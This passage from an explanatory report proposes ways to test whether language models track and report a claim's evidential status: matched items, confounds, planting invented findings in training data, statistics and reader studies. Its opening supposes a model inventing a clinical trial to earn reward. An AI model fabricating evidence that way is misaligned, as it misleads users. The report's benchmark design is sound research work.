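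A system with retrieved papers could produce the third answer much as Zyskind's template does, by checking each paper separately and assembling the results. A model answering from its weights might instead invent a trial to get the reward. Kalai and colleagues' scoring could discourage this. Suppose a correctly described trial earns one point, an invented one loses three, and "I can't identify the trials behind this claim" earns zero. The model then scores best on average by describing a trial only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

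## How to test whether a model tracks and reports status

Suppose someone asks about the memory supplement, and a model mentions that a replication with 400 participants found no effect. The model may have weighed the evidence, or it may add a similar warning to every answer about health. If the answer omits the replication, the model may not have learned about it, may have learned about it but not used it, or may have used it without reporting it. Separate tests of recognition, weight, reporting and updating can distinguish these cases.

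### Four parts

| Part | What testers do | A good result for the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Ask directly, in a fresh session, about the claim's status | Yes to "Did a replication fail?" and no to "Has the journal retracted the trial?" |
| Weight | Ask how likely the claim is, with and without the status | A drop from 50% to about 10% after a replication with 90% power fails |
| Reporting | Ask an ordinary question that involves a decision and doesn't mention status | The answer mentions the failed replication |
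| Updating | Tell the model, after it has answered, that the status has changed | The answer changes only if the news bears on it |

Yes-or-no questions about a claim's status have to include wrong statuses as well as right ones. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then on text that gave a different answer. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked yes-or-no questions, they confirmed both the new answer and the old one. A model could likewise agree that a paper is in good standing and also that its journal has retracted it. The test can solve this by averaging the share of right statuses the model accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects, so that a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

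A test of how much weight a model gives to evidential status needs a separate target for each status. In the earlier examples, learning that a trial was unreviewed should lower a probability of 50% by about 3 points, and learning of a high-powered failed replication should lower it by about 40. A model that lowered it by 20 points in both cases would be far off in each, even though its average drop would be close to right.

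Some test items can have exact correct answers. Li and colleagues told models that a source's earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly kept the source and its claim the same and varied only the source's stated record. If a yes-or-no claim starts at even odds and the source is equally accurate on true and false claims, its endorsement should raise the claim's probability to 95% or 55%, depending on the stated record. A model that raises its probability by the same amount in both cases is not using the source's reliability, even if it can describe peer review accurately.

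Asking a model which source it trusts more can't replace this measurement. Schuster and colleagues compared models' direct ratings of sources with the choices they made between conflicting statements. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly preferred one kind of source when asked and the other kind when choosing.

Testers should use several kinds of question to test reporting, because phrasing affects what a model reports. Zyskind tried five phrasings on two models, and "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest reporting gaps. For the supplement, testers could ask whether to buy a year's supply, request a plan for a forgetful parent, or ask for a short explanation of the research.

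A test of updating needs cases where the answer should stay the same. If a journal retracts the small supplement trial for fraud, "probably doesn't work" is still the right answer, because the trial with 400 participants still stands. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open models on a much simpler problem. The models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. When that candidate also had the highest score, the models kept the right answer only 46.7% of the time. When another candidate scored higher, they switched correctly 93.1% of the time. A test with only the second kind of case would have made them look very good at updating. When the models gave a brief reason before answering, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%.

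### Matched items

To find out whether a model responds to status, testers can write one invented study and change only the sentence that gives its status. Each of these sentences has twelve words:

| Status | Sentence added to the study |
|---|---|
| Preprint | "The team posted the paper online, and no outside expert reviewed it." |
| Peer reviewed | "The journal published the paper after two outside experts had reviewed it." |
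| Replicated | "A second team repeated the trial with 400 people and confirmed it." |
| Failed to replicate | "A second team repeated the trial with 400 people and found nothing." |
| Retracted | "The journal retracted the paper because the team had invented the data." |

Each study also comes as an abstract and as a full text, which makes ten versions of each study. Twenty invented studies give 200 items. Testers can pad the abstracts with irrelevant text, such as a journal's instructions to authors, to keep the length constant.

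Having only the abstract doesn't always matter. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 rerun the analyses behind published claims. The model came very close to the original effect size in 24% of studies when it had the full paper and in 22% when it had only the abstract. It had the data in both cases, so it depended less on the text. So testers should decide what the missing text would have changed for each item, instead of rewarding a model for being less confident about every abstract.

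When the prompt includes the status sentence, the recognition questions mainly test reading comprehension. A harder version puts the information where people find it in practice, such as in a banner above the paper or in a separate retraction notice. Neither version tests what a model remembers. For that, testers need either real papers, which introduce more confounds, or findings they add to the training data themselves.

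### Other explanations for a good score

A model may respond to a word in the text instead of tracking a claim's status. In Thelwall's test of retracted papers, three of the supposedly sound articles had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models had the full text of these articles, they gave the right answer in eight of nine attempts, but they missed most of the retractions that the text didn't mention. Testers should remove such cues from any test of memory. They should also run a simple word-counting program on the items without their status sentences. If the program can predict the status, the remaining text contains cues to it.

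A model may also respond to anything that sounds authoritative. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) independently varied the credibility of a news outlet and the quality of the article, and added cues unrelated to the outlet, such as an author's credentials or a professional layout. A status test could add "The lead author is a professor" to some items. If that sentence raises a model's confidence as much as a successful replication does, the model isn't tracking status.

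Fame is harder to control for when a test uses real papers. Zyskind checked whether models already recognised research ideas from 2022 and 2023 conference submissions. The check flagged 72% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel and 33% of those they had rated least novel, so a model could predict the ratings partly from familiarity. Retracted papers that attracted news coverage pose the same problem. A test needs to pair each one with a sound paper from the same field that has similar citations and coverage. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a similar approach when they balanced their news outlets by popularity.

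Publication date can also give away a study's status, because older papers have had more time to be replicated or retracted. Invented studies can all have the same date, but real ones must be paired with others from the same year. Any change in a real study's status must also have happened well before the model's training data ends. The version of each paper matters too. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, took finance papers from conference programmes because a programme preserves the version presented at the meeting, while the repository SSRN shows only the latest one.

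A model's memory of a real study can override the prompt's description of it. In Zyskind's test, replacing the closest paper in the prompt cut hedging by 47 points if the model didn't remember that paper, but by only 14 if it did. Testers can avoid this problem by inventing studies, as long as a search for the studies' names finds nothing. If they use real studies, they can first ask the model about each paper without supplying any text, then analyse the papers it recognises separately.

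The last confound is the model that grades the answers. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, lists known biases of such judges towards answers that are fluent, long, confident or in a particular position. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated a text slightly higher when told they had written it than when told another assistant had, but they corrected wrong answers every time under either attribution. Asking a judge a factual question, such as "Does this answer state that a replication failed?", is therefore safer than asking it to rate how well the answer handles uncertainty.

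Zyskind's two AI judges, which came from different companies, agreed on 87% of 1,215 answers. To allow for lucky agreement, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score was 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But two models can share a bias, so people should also check a random sample of the labels.

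### Findings planted in the training data

Matched items show how a model uses a status given in its prompt. Developers can test whether training teaches a model to track status by planting invented findings in a small corpus, training the model on it, and asking questions without supplying the documents. *FictionalQA* provides documents about invented events with matching questions, but a status experiment would also need status labels.

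1. Write 300 plausible findings and divide them equally among the five statuses.
2. Within each status, describe 20 findings in 10 documents each, 20 in 100 and 20 in 1,000. Every document about a finding must describe the same study, because a thousand independent studies would be good reason to believe it.
3. Put the status label in every document, both before the text and after the claim.
4. Add other findings whose labels predict whether later texts confirm or contradict them, so that the model has a reason to take the labels into account.
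5. Mix in ordinary text, train the model, and run the four parts of the test.
6. Repeat the training with the statuses rotated among the findings, so that an unusually believable finding doesn't always have the same label.

The 300 findings take 111,000 documents, or about 55 million tokens at 500 tokens each, a tiny fraction of the trillion tokens used to train Comma. Developers may not need to write that many distinct documents, since Slocum and colleagues found that models learned plausible false facts about as well from fewer documents repeated more often. The ordinary text is necessary because training on a narrow set of documents biases a model towards their content. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), mixing in unrelated text reduced that bias.

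Suppose the developers then ask how likely each finding is to be true. They can separate the effects of repetition and status by fitting

log-odds of the model's probability = a + b × log₁₀(documents) + c × status

where status is 1 for a replicated finding and 0 for one that failed to replicate. The table gives invented results for three models.

| Finding | Tracks status (b = 0.1, c = 4) | Counts repetitions (b = 1, c = 0) | Does some of both (b = 1, c = 1.5) |
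|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated, 10 documents | 88% | 40% | 62% |
| Replicated, 1,000 documents | 90% | 83% | 92% |
| Failed to replicate, 10 documents | 12% | 40% | 27% |
| Failed to replicate, 1,000 documents | 14% | 83% | 73% |

The most informative test compares a replicated finding that appears in 10 documents with a failed one that appears in 1,000. A model that tracks status gives the replicated finding a much higher probability, while one that counts repetitions favors the failed finding. The model in the last column responds to status but still gives the failed finding a higher probability because it appeared in so many more documents. The developers would have missed this if they had put every finding in the same number of documents.

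Ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, is a real case with the same structure. As Chauhan describes, many papers supported it before a large 2016 replication across several laboratories found little evidence for it.

A model that judges claims by how often they are repeated might still name every label correctly when asked, which would show that it remembers status but doesn't use it. A model can also use status without remembering it, as when Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned less from unreliable definitions but kept no usable record of their tags.

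Developers can also plant contradictory documents about one finding, which gives an exact baseline like the one Krestnikov used for mathematics problems. If 80% of the documents report a gain and 20% report none, a model that only reproduces frequencies gives the gain a probability of 80%. If the 20% are labeled as reports of a large failed replication, a model that tracks status should assign the gain a much lower probability.

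Developers should measure the probability a model assigns to a claim as well as how often it hedges. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), repeated false statements moved probability from right answers to wrong ones without making models more uncertain. A model that has learned a weak finding through repetition may therefore show no sign of uncertainty about it.

Recognition questions should come in both open and yes-or-no forms. Davidson and colleagues found that models could confirm a new fact before they could produce it, so a model may correctly confirm that a finding failed to replicate but be unable to give that status in answer to an open question. To test updating, the developers can continue training the model on retraction notices for some of the findings, then ask about both the old and new status.

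### The numbers for 200 items

Suppose a model recognises the status of 180 of the 200 matched items when asked separately, and states it plainly in 60 ordinary answers. Recognition is then 90% and plain statement 30%, which gives a reporting gap of 60 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n items is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model states the status of 30% of 200 items, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 36%. If it recognises the status of 90% of them, the interval is about 86% to 94%. The gap between the two rates has an interval of about 53 to 67 points, provided the model never states a status that it fails to recognise.

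These intervals assume that the items are independent, but the items come from only 20 studies, and some studies may be easier to describe than others. If answers about the same study have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the interval for plain statement widens to about 21% to 39%. Using more studies with fewer versions of each would give a more precise result. Comparing statuses also takes more items. Each status has only 40, so a rate of 30% has an interval of about 16% to 44% even if the answers are independent.

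Errors by the judge can matter as much as chance. If it misses a share m of real statements and wrongly finds a statement in a share f of the other answers,

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

With both error rates at 10%, an observed 30% corresponds to a true rate of only 25%.

A model could close the reporting gap by attaching a warning to everything, so the test should also include settled claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A simple score is

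score = share of items with the status stated − share of settled claims with a needless caveat

A model that never warns scores 0, and so does one that warns about everything. The example model would score 25 if it added needless caveats to 5% of settled claims. A model that stated the status of 70% of the items but added caveats to half of the settled claims would score 20. "More research is needed" counts as a caveat but not as a statement of status, so adding it everywhere can't raise a model's score.

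Existing measures of hedging can help find these caveats. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) counts hedges and disclaimers in answers on contested and settled topics, and *Jagged Judges* (2026) rates hedging from 1 (none) to 5 (so much that the position is hard to identify). Both measure the amount of hedging, so a judge also needs to see the evidence to decide whether a caveat is needless. Long answers may deserve some leeway. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, allows one to three hedges in a typical caption before applying a penalty.

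### Where true labels come from

Testers can assign any status to invented studies, but they need an outside source of labels to test a model on real claims. Retraction records are the clearest source because they give a date and usually a reason. Replication projects such as SCORE are more informative about whether a claim is true, but the label depends on the criterion for a successful replication. For medical claims, expert panels publish evidence grades.

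Testers could keep the wording from revealing the grade by writing each claim from only the topic and type of service, as Tayebi Arasteh did for claims from the US Preventive Services Task Force. The task force was the only one of Tayebi Arasteh's sources with claims at all four levels, but it supplied too few for a large test, so testers would also need claims from other panels.

Experts often disagree about such grades. Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, reviewers can lower a rating for imprecision, which usually means the studies have too little data. *Assessing imprecision in Cochrane systematic reviews* repeated these judgements using the official handbook and reached a different one in 30% of reviews (κ = 0.43). If testers used the new judgements as labels, a model that matched the original reviewers perfectly would be marked wrong on those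 30%. Agreement can be higher, as in *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, where pairs of reviewers had GRADE kappas from 0.5 to 1.0.

Experts can disagree about what a single dataset shows. Holtdirk and colleagues compared published findings with reanalyses by independent researchers, who reached the original conclusion in 83% of the studies but found an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 28%. A label such as "reproduced" therefore needs a stated definition of success. Testers should have at least two people grade each claim, report how often they agreed, and score models separately on the claims they disagreed about.

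### Readers' decisions

A model can score well on all four parts without helping anyone. Zyskind used other AI models as readers, which is cheap but can't show what people would do. A better test would randomly give people an unqualified answer, a vague hedge, a probability, or a statement of the claim's evidential status, and let them spend a little real money on products whose claims have different levels of support.

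Stating a claim's status should reduce spending on products whose claims failed to replicate, but not on products whose claims replicated. A drop in both would mean that readers had become more suspicious in general, as happened with hedged news about vaccines. The test would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who buy a product. Another group could receive an answer that leaves out the claim's status, along with a general guide such as the checklist in *Using an expert survey and user feedback to construct PRECHECK*, which helps non-scientists judge preprints. If that group did equally well, the model's statement would have added little.

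Testers should also question people again a few weeks later. Jhang cites classic research in which people at first discounted claims from untrustworthy sources but did so less as time passed. Readers may likewise remember the claim that a supplement improves memory but forget that the trial was unreviewed.

### What existing benchmarks cover

| Part | Closest existing tests | What they leave out |
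|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Thelwall on retractions, Tayebi Arasteh on evidence grades | Preprints, and nearly all replications |
| Weight | Learn2Discern, Schuster and colleagues | Scientific papers whose status changes |
| Reporting | Zyskind on whether anyone has studied a question | How far anyone has checked a finding |
| Updating | Park and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues | Changes in the status of scientific claims |

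Some other benchmarks test related abilities. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. When given incorrect evidence, every model tested built it into a coherent but false conclusion. This is relevant to how much weight models give evidence, but the models had to notice that the evidence was wrong, not respond to a known status. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) is about detecting retracted biomedical articles, not testing whether a model takes a retraction into account when it answers a question. Chauhan proposes testing whether AI systems that do research take retractions into account, but doesn't run such a test.

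Searches of arXiv for papers posted since June 2025 found no benchmark that directly tests whether models recognise preprints, though one may exist elsewhere. Lu and colleagues came closest when they asked GPT-4o whether finance papers from 2024 conferences had been published. For 90% of the papers, it said it didn't know. They were only checking that the model wasn't remembering the outcomes. Its training data ended before the conferences, so "I don't know" was usually the best answer.

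A direct test would be fairly easy to build from Crossref's links between preprints and journal articles. Testers could pair a preprint that a journal published well before the model's training data ended with an unpublished one from the same server, field and month. They would have to check the unpublished ones by hand, since some links are missing.
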